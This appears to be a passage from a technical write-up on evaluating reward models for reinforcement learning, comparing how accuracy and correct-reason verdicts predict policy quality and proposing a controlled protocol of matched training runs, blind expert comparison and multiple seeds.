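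Across the reward models of Lai and colleagues, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policy, while the share of verdicts with both the right label and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. There were only a handful of models, and their HelpSteer3 accuracies all lie between 73% and 76%. Lai and colleagues also trained several of them to give matching reasons, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Still, checking reasons would suit a transfer test, because a model that prefers the right medical answer for its bullet points will fail when the wrong answer has them.

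Since no offline measure reliably predicts the outcome, a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should train policies with at least two reward models, one trained with the outside data and one without. Both runs need the same prompts, learning rate and number of steps. The NVIDIA runs, in which the reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy, did not match on all of these. Target-domain experts who did not label the training pairs should compare the answers without knowing which policy produced them, and the developer should record answer lengths. Running two or three seeds per reward model would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs.
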